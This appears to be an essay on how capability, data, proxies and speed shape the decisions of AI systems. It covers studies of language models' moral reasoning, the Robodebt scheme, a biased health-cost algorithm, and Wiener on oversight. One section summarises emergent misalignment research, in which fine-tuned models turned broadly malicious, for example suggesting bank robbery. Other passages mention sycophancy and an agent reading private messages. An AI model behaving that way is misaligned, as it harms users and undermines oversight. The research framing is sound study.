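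In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how long reasoning affects the kind of mistakes models make. They divided a model's error into squared bias and variance. Variance is the square of the noise that makes human experts inconsistent, and it is high if a model answers the same question differently on different attempts. They defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are completely inconsistent. In the earlier example of waiting times, error-incoherence was 1 for the doctors and 0 for the formula.

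Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally running each question at least 30 times. The longer a model's reasoning, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. This is partly because hard questions tend to produce long reasoning. But even among a model's answers to the same question, those that followed unusually long reasoning were more incoherent, though about as accurate on average.

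Accuracy improved when the models were allowed to reason more, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, so it would be wrong to conclude that giving models more time makes them erratic. A model that reasons for unusually long without being told to may be stuck on the problem.

In a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, although the rise was noisy. The larger models still made fewer mistakes overall. For example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, while a larger one has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 3. The larger model is better on both measures and has half the total error, but its error-incoherence is higher because variance makes up 60% of its error instead of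 40%.

Few of these questions were about morals, so the study is only indirect evidence about moral judgement. If the same pattern holds for moral questions, two families who ask a model about the same hard choice for a dying parent could get different advice by chance. A language model that reasons at length about a difficult case partly loses the consistency that helps fixed formulas beat human experts. Users can recover some of that consistency by averaging several answers, which in the study reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged. Averaging works for advice, but not for an action that nobody can undo.

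The results also weaken a prediction that people draw from the orthogonality thesis, that a very capable machine which goes wrong will pursue the wrong goal very consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect many failures to look more like industrial accidents. But they studied tasks with clear targets, where they thought the training objective was close to what people wanted. They worry that when people specify an objective badly, the resulting bias will dominate as more capable models eliminate other errors. This worry is very close to the neutral view that a more capable system will serve a bad objective better.

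### Principled words and less principled choices

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted people's moral reasoning into six stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used his scheme to study more than 600 responses from 13 language models. The models answered six dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Another language model then assigned each response to a stage.

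| Stage | Main kind of reason | Models' responses | Typical human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | About 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | About 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | About 15% |
| 4 | Following rules | 10% | About 50% |
| 5 | Abstract principles | 55% | About 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethics | 31% | About 5% |

On this scale, the models reason at a higher level than most adults. But even the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 5.17, and all 13 averages lay between 5 and 6. Size made a small difference, mostly up to about 70 billion parameters. If moral reasoning developed with capability, we would expect weak models to talk about punishment and self-interest, and only strong ones to talk about human dignity. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught all of them to sound principled, which they call "moral ventriloquism".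 Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to like answers that mention rights and harm.

Such ratings are a doubtful guide to moral quality for another reason. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how models that learn to match users' beliefs can become sycophantic, giving answers that people will like rather than true ones.

Most of the 13 models made choices that broadly fit their explanations, but a few appealed to high principles while making choices that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4. Such a gap could mean that a model only sounds principled. The gap was largest in three medium-sized models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) and smallest in two large ones trained for extended reasoning (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking). These results give some support to the idea that better reasoning helps, although the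 study's main argument is that the models' moral language is superficial.

It is also unclear what a "stage 4 choice" would be, because Kohlberg classified people by the reasons they gave, and different reasons can lead to the same choice. Someone can refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he thinks everyone's property deserves respect. A mismatch between explanation and choice is easier to show when the explanation clearly supports the opposite choice.

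The results also call for caution because the models that assigned the stages had similar training to the models they were judging, so they may have given higher stages to answers that used familiar vocabulary. Kasat and colleagues found that three different judge models gave similar averages, but they recommend using human judges in later work. The models' consistency across all six dilemmas also doesn't establish that they fail to reason about the details, though Kasat and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. A good lawyer may appeal to rights in every case and still notice how the cases differ.

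A better test is to ask a model about its general values and then about particular cases. MINT Lab reports that Nunes and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model was fairly consistent within each questionnaire, but its stated values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in its judgements about cases. The figure for people was higher but still low, at 17% to 38%.

These models fit Sparrow's view that a machine cannot stand behind its words, but he can't easily cite them as evidence, because he would say the same of a machine whose words and choices matched perfectly. The findings support the neutral view more, because a model can learn to discuss ethics very well without those discussions having much influence on what it chooses.

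### The right answer for the wrong reason

In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices without being told whether a person or a language model had written them. Overall, they agreed with the human justifications no more than with the model's, and in especially difficult moral cases they preferred the model's. They identified the source correctly less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, so a bias in favour of machines does not explain these results.

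This is good evidence of moral performance, but much weaker evidence of moral competence, which depends on why a model gives the answers it does. Haas and colleagues call one obstacle to evaluating moral competence the facsimile problem (*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, *Nature*, 2026). A model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data without responding to the reasons themselves. Since models have been trained on most of the well-known dilemmas and philosophers' writing about them, a good answer to a famous dilemma may show only that the model has memorized it.

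Their remedy is to invent cases that a model is unlikely to have seen and where its usual associations would mislead it. In one case, described in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO's article on the paper, *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This sounds a little like incest, but the usual objections do not apply in the same way. A model that condemns it as incest may be reacting to a few words about fathers, sons and reproduction.

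Researchers can also test whether a model's answer changes when they alter something that should make no difference. According to UAB Reporter, the *Nature* paper cites work in which models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions when they had to write a brief reply instead of choosing from a list. OKDIARIO adds that a model's answer may also change when someone reorders the sentences or gives the same case a different label. If a model gives a kidney to the patient in option A, but gives it to the other patient when researchers swap the labels A and B, its choice depends on the letter, which can't justify denying either patient the kidney.

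People are sensitive to wording too, so some inconsistency is compatible with moral competence, but the amount matters. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study of 20 models by Yuan and colleagues, in which state-of-the-art models gave consistent answers only 60% to 80% of the time when the same dilemma appeared in different forms. The models also had strong preferences, such as choosing truth over loyalty in 93% of cases, and kept to them even when the researchers specified bad consequences. Larger models kept to their preferences more firmly. Depending on the case, that might be admirable steadiness or a failure to take the consequences into account.

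Haas and colleagues do not think clever tests will solve everything, because reasonable people and whole cultures disagree about what is appropriate. A model's moral skill may also vary with the language of the conversation. In research that MINT Lab describes, GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students on a test of moral reasoning in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, while ChatGPT and a Llama 2 model did no better than chance in Hindi. This supports the view that knowledge improves judgement, at least in the minimal sense that a model cannot judge a question well if it barely understands it.

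### Noticing what matters

Most published dilemmas mention little besides the morally important facts, while real cases usually include many other details. The hardest part of a housing officer's job may be noticing the one sentence in a forty-page file, between a gas bill and a note about parking, that mentions a neighbour heard screaming.

In two experiments, Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when more information was needed. The first experiment used standard short cases, and the models generally did better than the ordinary participants. According to MINT Lab, GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five tasks.

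For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases that mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. Several of the models were now significantly worse than people at identifying the important facts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance dropped sharply. The first experiment used standard cases, whose writers had already chosen which facts to include, so the models had much less selecting to do themselves.

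This study supports the Aristotelian view better than the others do. On that view, a system that has learned only from ready-made examples should miss things that a thoughtful person would notice. The models failed in roughly that way while ordinary people did better, so the comparison is fair. But only several of the six models did badly. If some models can find the buried facts, the others may have failed because of how they were trained rather than because they are machines.

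In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models, and found that very little research had tested this skill. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what was relevant. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. None checked whether the explanation a model gave was the real basis of its verdict, so nearly all of this work measures performance.

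In 52 of the papers, researchers marked models against a reference answer, such as the majority view of a group of paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range and rest on adequate reasons, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. A model could then improve without moving closer to the average opinion, so researchers could distinguish moral progress from conformity.

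All of these experiments used models from before mid-2026, some of them now several generations old. Newer models may be much better at finding buried facts, so repeating the second experiment with them would be one of the more useful follow-ups. Two papers from September 2026 still express doubt about current systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the known failures as evidence against robust moral competence, even when a model's answers are persuasive. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, and proposes testing the structure of a model's moral judgements before deciding which values the model should have.

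### Knowing better and doing better

Snoswell and colleagues separate the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and think that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. People can show the same gap, as when someone gives excellent advice about honesty and then cheats on his taxes. In nearly all studies of moral judgement, researchers ask a model what somebody should do. A model acting as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself, has to recognise that a moral question has come up without anyone pointing it out.

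Snoswell and colleagues say that how well a language model understands moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave accordingly. If this is true, it counts against the premise that knowing what is right leads to doing it. For example, an agent asked to find a date for an office move might read the staff's private messages to see when they are free, even though it might well have called this unacceptable if asked beforehand.

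Moral knowledge can still be useful to an agent. Snoswell and colleagues see the gap between understanding and behaviour as an opportunity, since a model that can recognise good conduct can help train another model, or itself, to behave better. Early evidence suggests that this works. MINT Lab describes a 2021 study in which Hendrycks and colleagues used a language model's knowledge of ordinary morality to steer agents through text-based games. The agents behaved immorally 39% less and did no worse at the games.

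This result fits Hume's view that reason alone does not motivate action. The language model already had the moral knowledge, but the agents' behaviour improved only when the researchers used that knowledge to shape the agents' goals. Training can also make behaviour worse. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct also behaves badly in unrelated situations.

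## How far inputs and purpose settle the worth of a system

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the early nineteenth century, recalled in his memoirs that a member of the House of Lords and a member of the House of Commons had, on separate occasions, asked him the same question: if he put wrong figures into the machine, "will the right answers come out?" Babbage could not understand what confusion of ideas had led them to ask it. Programmers now make his point by saying "garbage in, garbage out".

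People usually apply the slogan to data, but a capable system can go wrong in four ways before it decides anything. Its data may be false, or true but unrepresentative of the people it will be used on. Its builders may have chosen a bad proxy, or its users may have a bad purpose. The council's housing system could have any of these faults.

| Fault | Example | Likely effect of a more capable system |
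|---|---|---|
| False data | A record says that an applicant owes rent she has paid | It may notice that the record conflicts with others |
| Unrepresentative data | The records cover only people who have rented before | It learns more about those people and still has to guess about the rest |
| Bad proxy | It predicts who will pay rent, when the council cares about need | It predicts rent payments better |
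| Bad purpose | The council wants to keep out a religious minority | It gets better at recognising members of the minority |

### How true figures became false debts

False data can arise without a typing error or a lie. An Australian government agency produced them from accurate tax records in a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019.

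People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains how the scheme checked these reports against the tax office's yearly figures. The system divided a person's yearly earnings evenly among the fortnights. If the average did not match what the person had reported for a fortnight, the system might automatically generate a debt.

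Suppose a student earns $13,000 between July and December, which is $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She loses her job at the new year, claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports no income. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so her tax record shows $13,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 to get an average of $500 a fortnight, compares that with the zero she reported, and treats her as having hidden $6,500 while on benefits. If, for illustration, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system will calculate an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in total, even though she owes nothing.

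The agency started with true figures but wrongly assumed that she earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report on the scheme, points out in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he had warned about the problem in 2017 and thought at the time that the government could not possibly be doing it.

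A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, published its findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The agency had used averages before, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the report as quoted in LSJ, an Australian law magazine. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. If they could not, or did not reply, the agency took money out of their current benefits, sent debt collectors, or seized their tax refunds, according to a passage of the report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

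The robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Critics attacked the scheme heavily in 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based on income averaging.

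Robodebt's calculation was little more than division, so it is a poor example of a highly capable machine going wrong. A faster computer would have sent the student the same bill sooner. A more intelligent system might have flagged that she could have earned $13,000 in a year while earning nothing for half of it, and requested her payslips. But even a system that reasoned perfectly could not have worked out her fortnightly earnings from the yearly total, because many different patterns of earnings add up to $13,000.

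### Records of the wrong people

A set of records can also mislead even when every entry is correct. Suppose a program for diagnosing heart disease learns from the records of patients, 90% of whom are men. It diagnoses 95% of men and 70% of women correctly. If its makers test it on similar patients, they will truthfully report an accuracy of 92.5%. In a clinic where half the patients are women, its accuracy will be 82.5%, and most of the patients it misdiagnoses will be women.

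In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus describe software that struggles to detect the faces of Black people, probably because its makers trained it mostly on images of white people. More images would help if enough of them showed Black people. Sometimes, though, nobody can collect the missing data. In the bail study, for instance, records of released defendants, however many there were, could not show directly how the jailed ones would have behaved.

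Records may also reflect the habits of whoever collected them. Kusner and Loftus note that past racial bias in policing can affect a person's number of previous offences. If people in two districts break the law equally often, but the police patrol one twice as heavily, that district may well have twice as many arrests. A model trained on the arrests could predict future arrests very well, but its users would be wrong to treat its predictions as predictions of crime.

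### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. Many health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. The help is expensive, so they use algorithms to choose who gets it. Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two other colleagues examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

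The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all enrolled at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for extra help and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' actual health. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

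The algorithm's objective was to predict what a patient's care would cost, and it did this well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a later study of the same problem, reports that it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But care for equally sick Black and white patients did not cost the same amount, because they did not have equal access to it.

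| Average per patient per year | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Cost of care | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| Emergency visits | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more. They saw doctors less often for ordinary appointments and went to emergency departments nearly twice as often. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this kind of fault label bias, meaning that the quantity a model learns to predict is a biased substitute for the one that matters.

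Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how much the fault affected selection. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the disparity and did not come from running a better algorithm.

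The researchers also tried changing the label, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict, to something closer to need. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they judged each alternative by how much it narrowed the gap in illness between Black patients and healthier white patients with the same score. *Science*'s summary of Obermeyer and colleagues' paper states that dropping cost as a proxy eliminates the bias. "Eliminates" may be too strong, since a count of diagnosed illnesses is also a proxy, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. Still, the remedy was a better choice of what to predict. A more powerful algorithm with the old label would have predicted costs more precisely but still given sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients.

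### Rewarding part of what people want

Cost was at least related to illness, so a hospital that selected patients by cost probably helped sicker people than one that selected them at random. A proxy can be useful up to a point and harmful beyond it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies where that point lies, using a mathematical model in which a person values several features of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine can eventually increase the features it is rewarded for only by reducing the others.

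Suppose, for example, that the staff of a care home have 100 hours a week to divide between x hours of medical checks and y hours of conversation with residents. The first few hours of each do the most good, so let the true value to residents be √x + √y, where x + y = 100. The owner can count the checks but not the conversations, so he rewards his scheduling program for x alone.

| Hours of checks (x) | Hours of conversation (y) | Program's reward | True value |
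|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

At first the program helps. When x is 10, one more hour of checks adds about 0.16 to the true value, and one less hour of conversation takes away only about 0.05. The two amounts are equal when x is 50. After that, each hour the program moves from conversation to checks does more harm than good, although its reward keeps rising at the same rate. A mediocre program that got stuck at 60 hours of checks would leave the residents better off than an excellent one that reached 100. The fault would also be hard for the owner to spot, because the program's early results would have given him good reason to trust it.

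The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper describes a worse outcome than this example. It gives conditions under which a machine that pursues any incomplete objective for long enough makes the person worse off without limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one of the neglected features must be able to fall very low. The care home doesn't meet the second condition, since conversation cannot fall below zero hours and the true value never drops below 10. The result holds whatever method the machine uses to pursue its objective.

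The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but reward the system only for revenue and engagement. In the model, total value rises for a while and then falls, whichever two of the four they reward. The theorem assumes that the machine never stops optimising and that its designers never change its instructions. Few real systems are left alone like that, so the theorem is better read as a reason to intervene than as a forecast.

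One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective leaves out, so that any gain in reward is also a real gain. This would protect the residents' 90 hours of conversation, but because all the hours are already in use, it would also prevent the useful increase in checks from 10 hours to 50.

The other is to keep revising the objective, always rewarding whatever matters most at the time. The owner would reward checks only until they reached 50 hours. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can respond. The owner must also be able to tell when residents begin to need company more than another blood-pressure reading, which is what he found hard to measure in the first place.

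### When training data change conduct

Training data supply a language model with facts, but they can also change its utilities, the U in the expected-utility formula, and not only its probabilities, the P. Betley and colleagues reported an example in 2025, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class.

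In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the experiment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and used GPT-4o to write three sets of answers: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

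The models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned in every field, but those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Before fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas. Training on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't depend on removing safeguards. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model that never saw bad answers written by someone else and was simply rewarded when its own answers were inaccurate.

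Later studies report very different rates, depending on the data, the model and how researchers count. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, takes 50 answers to each question, 400 in all, and calculates the share that pass two thresholds. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on one selection of 5% of the bad data led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% led to only 20%.

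Mixing ordinary data into harmful training data can weaken its effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on datasets that were half harmful advice about money, sport or medicine and half ordinary conversation. Only one model became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, give or take 8 points.

An overall misalignment rate also doesn't show which questions a model misbehaves on, or how. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen data sets using the same procedure, and found that models with almost the same overall rate could differ substantially in how they misbehaved.

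To explain this, Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for patterns of internal activity that had become stronger after fine-tuning, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Some of the reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. It seems that the model had learned from its original training data how a malicious character behaves, and that training it to give bad advice led it to behave that way.

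These results support the neutral view in one respect. Six thousand wrong answers about car maintenance contain no argument for robbing banks, and the model presumably knew as much about right and wrong after training on them as before, but this knowledge did not prevent its conduct from changing. The results fit less well with the idea that engineers can choose a machine's knowledge and its goals separately. Nobody chose the goal of promoting robbery, and the model's knowledge of human character seems to have determined how training on one narrow subject changed its behavior on others.

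The same connection can make the damage easy to repair. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. It is also less clear that companies would cause the problem by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned models on natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand.

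### "Garbage in, garbage out"

The slogan both understates and overstates the effect of training data on language models. It suggests that training a model on bad advice about cars should make it give bad advice about cars, but the effects went far beyond that. Yet when ordinary conversation made up half of the training data, the harmful half had little visible effect on most of the models.

Babbage claimed that his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer he never completed, could be built so that even if someone stopped it halfway and moved its number wheels to the wrong digits, the next calculation would still come out right. He thought this feature useless because the owner should keep the engine locked up. It also would not have helped someone who gave the engine the wrong question at the start.

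A system with several sources can correct some of the errors in each. Suppose three offices hold a record of whether an applicant has children, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). But if all three offices copied the same mistaken form, they will agree on the wrong answer. A system with wide knowledge is better able to catch errors because it can check a record against more things, including common sense about what is likely.

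Machines can help to find a bad proxy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method for detecting when a label misrepresents one group of patients. The researchers tried it on the health-cost problem, using 1,024 records, about 3% of those available. They compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as possible labels, and report that the method can identify the one that minimises the bias. So a system can use biased records to expose the bias in them, but AEquity still needed people who suspected a racial bias, knew each patient's race and had other labels to offer.

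A system finds mistakes in its data because they make it worse at its objective. A bad purpose is harder to correct in this way because it need not make the system worse at anything it measures. Suppose a government wants to imprison the members of a banned church, but its list of members contains wrong addresses and omits several villages. A capable system could correct the addresses and add the missing villages. More believers would then go to prison, though wrong addresses would no longer lead the police to people outside the church.

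Similarly, Kusner and Loftus think that making crime-prediction software more accurate would leave many of the ethical problems of policing untouched and could hide some of them, such as officers having no ties to the neighbourhoods they patrol. The same tools can also serve a better purpose. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses an algorithm that researchers built to reduce inequalities in how doctors diagnose pain.

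A language model might refuse to help the government, which could then try to train the refusal away. Emergent misalignment suggests that a model trained to help with one cruel task might also start giving the government itself malicious advice, although nobody seems to have tested this case.

A good purpose does not make a system good either. The hospital's algorithm and Robodebt both had reasonable aims, and both failed. Robodebt was so simple that the people who chose its data and formula had in effect decided every case before the first letter went out. A language model's developers decide much less in advance, because they may not foresee what it will learn from the examples they choose.

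### Who may set the purpose?

Cost was a bad proxy for illness, but it might have satisfied an insurer that only wanted to predict next year's bills. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. The two groups can differ, since some very sick people may gain little from another appointment. A hospital could aim to help the sickest patients, to do the most good, or to save money. With better data, it could tell which patients each aim favours, but not which aim is right.

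*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines a misaligned system as one that acts on a reward function different from "the true welfare of relevant humans". This definition leaves open who the relevant humans are and how to combine their interests when they conflict. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes only one person, so the problem does not arise there.

The person using a system can often decide what it is for, as when someone plans her own meals with a program or a shopkeeper uses software to order his stock. A public agency has less freedom. Australia's parliament had legislated that benefits depended on actual fortnightly earnings. Ministers belonged to an elected government and wanted to recover money for the budget, but neither fact entitled them to replace the legal test with an average. On the authority view, the scheme would have been illegitimate even if the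 averages had usually been close to actual earnings.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consult advocacy groups before it changes the benefits system, and listen to front-line staff when it designs new programmes. It also wanted departments to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It proposed a body to audit such systems. Kusner and Loftus similarly want developers to work with the people an algorithm is likely to affect.

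Consultation is a good way to discover mistakes. Many students, for example, could have told the agency that they worked only in the holidays. It is less useful when people understand one another perfectly but want different things. A government can also consult everyone and then ignore them.

Even then, people may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose half of the care home's residents value checks and conversation equally, as before, while the other half are in poor health and give checks double weight, so that the value to them is 2√x + √y. The first group would do best with 50 hours of checks and the second with 80. Both groups therefore want more checks when there are fewer than 50 hours and fewer when there are more than 80. They can agree that the owner's program, which aims for 100, has the wrong objective, without agreeing on the right one.

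Between 50 and 80 hours, however, each extra hour of checks benefits one group at the expense of the other, and a more capable program can't change that. Somebody has to choose the number of hours, and since the residents have to live with the result, they seem to have a better claim to choose, perhaps by voting, than the company that supplied the program.

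## What speed and scale do to decisions and to their correction

The residents of a care home can take a month to vote on how the staff should spend their hours. But for a patient who needs an operation tonight, a fairly good choice of hospital now may be worth more than a perfect one tomorrow.

### What speed buys

A decider should stop thinking when another minute of thought would improve the decision by less than the minute costs. Suppose a coordinator is choosing a hospital for a patient who needs a transfer. The quality of her choice runs from 0 to 1 and rises with t, the number of minutes she spends on it:

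quality = 1 − 0.5e^(−t/T)

With no thought at all, the quality is 0.5. T describes how slowly she thinks, since every T minutes the remaining shortfall shrinks to about 37% of what it was. Each minute of delay also costs the patient 0.01 on the same scale. The benefit of one more minute equals its cost when (0.5/T)e^(−t/T) = 0.01, so the best time to stop is:

t = T × ln(50/T)

Let T be 10 for the coordinator and 0.1 for a program that thinks a hundred times faster.

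| | Coordinator | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to stop | 16 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Quality of the choice | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Cost of the delay | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| Quality minus cost | 0.74 | 0.993 |

The patient waits less and also gets a better choice, because the program can evaluate the options more thoroughly in less time. This advantage grows in an emergency. If each minute of delay reduced the decision's value by 0.05, the coordinator should choose at once, at a quality of 0.5, while the program would still reach 0.995 in under half a minute.

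These gains are real, but only by the chosen measure of quality. If the hospital measures quality by journey length, the program will find a short journey in 37 seconds, even if it leads to a hospital with no burns unit. The formula also assumes that more thought always helps, which is doubtful for language models, because their answers become less consistent after unusually long reasoning. And more thought can't supply missing facts, so a faster program still won't account for an allergy that nobody recorded.

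Organisations often use speed to make more decisions rather than better ones. In an eight-hour day, the coordinator can make about 30 choices and the program about 770. If the hospital asks one person to check all 770, she has 37 seconds for each. By the formula, her own judgement would then reach a quality of only 0.53, barely better than no thought. If the program normally reaches 0.999, she would do more harm than good by overruling it, so her best policy is to approve everything. Her approval then adds nothing, even on a day when the program goes wrong. The hospital would need 26 people to give every choice 16 minutes.

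### Wiener's two time scales

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) worried that machines could act too fast for people to correct them. He began by rejecting the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and the inference that its owners can therefore always change its course. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers by studying past games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the people who had programmed them.

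His main argument requires only that machines be faster than people, not more intelligent. He allowed that we may eventually understand any machine we build. But if we understand what it did only after it has finished, our criticism may be correct and still useless. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react to seeing it.

An off switch does not solve the problem, because people control things by feedback. They act, see what happens and adjust. Wiener's example is locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his body. Similarly, someone who can stop a machine but doesn't know what it is doing cannot tell when to stop it.

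Wiener concluded that if a process is so fast and irrevocable that we can't get the information we need to intervene, we must be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight a push-button war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

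Another of his examples fits the argument less well. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. But unsold bottles are easy to see, and an owner who visited his warehouse would have had plenty of time to stop production. Criticism can therefore come too late even when the machine works at an ordinary pace, if nobody is looking or the sales figures arrive slowly.

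Getting a purpose right in advance is also very hard, as the care home's owner found when he rewarded medical checks. For most decisions, it seems wiser to make the process easier to reverse than to rely on a perfect objective. A bank that holds large transfers for a day can cancel a mistaken one, however quickly its software approved it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

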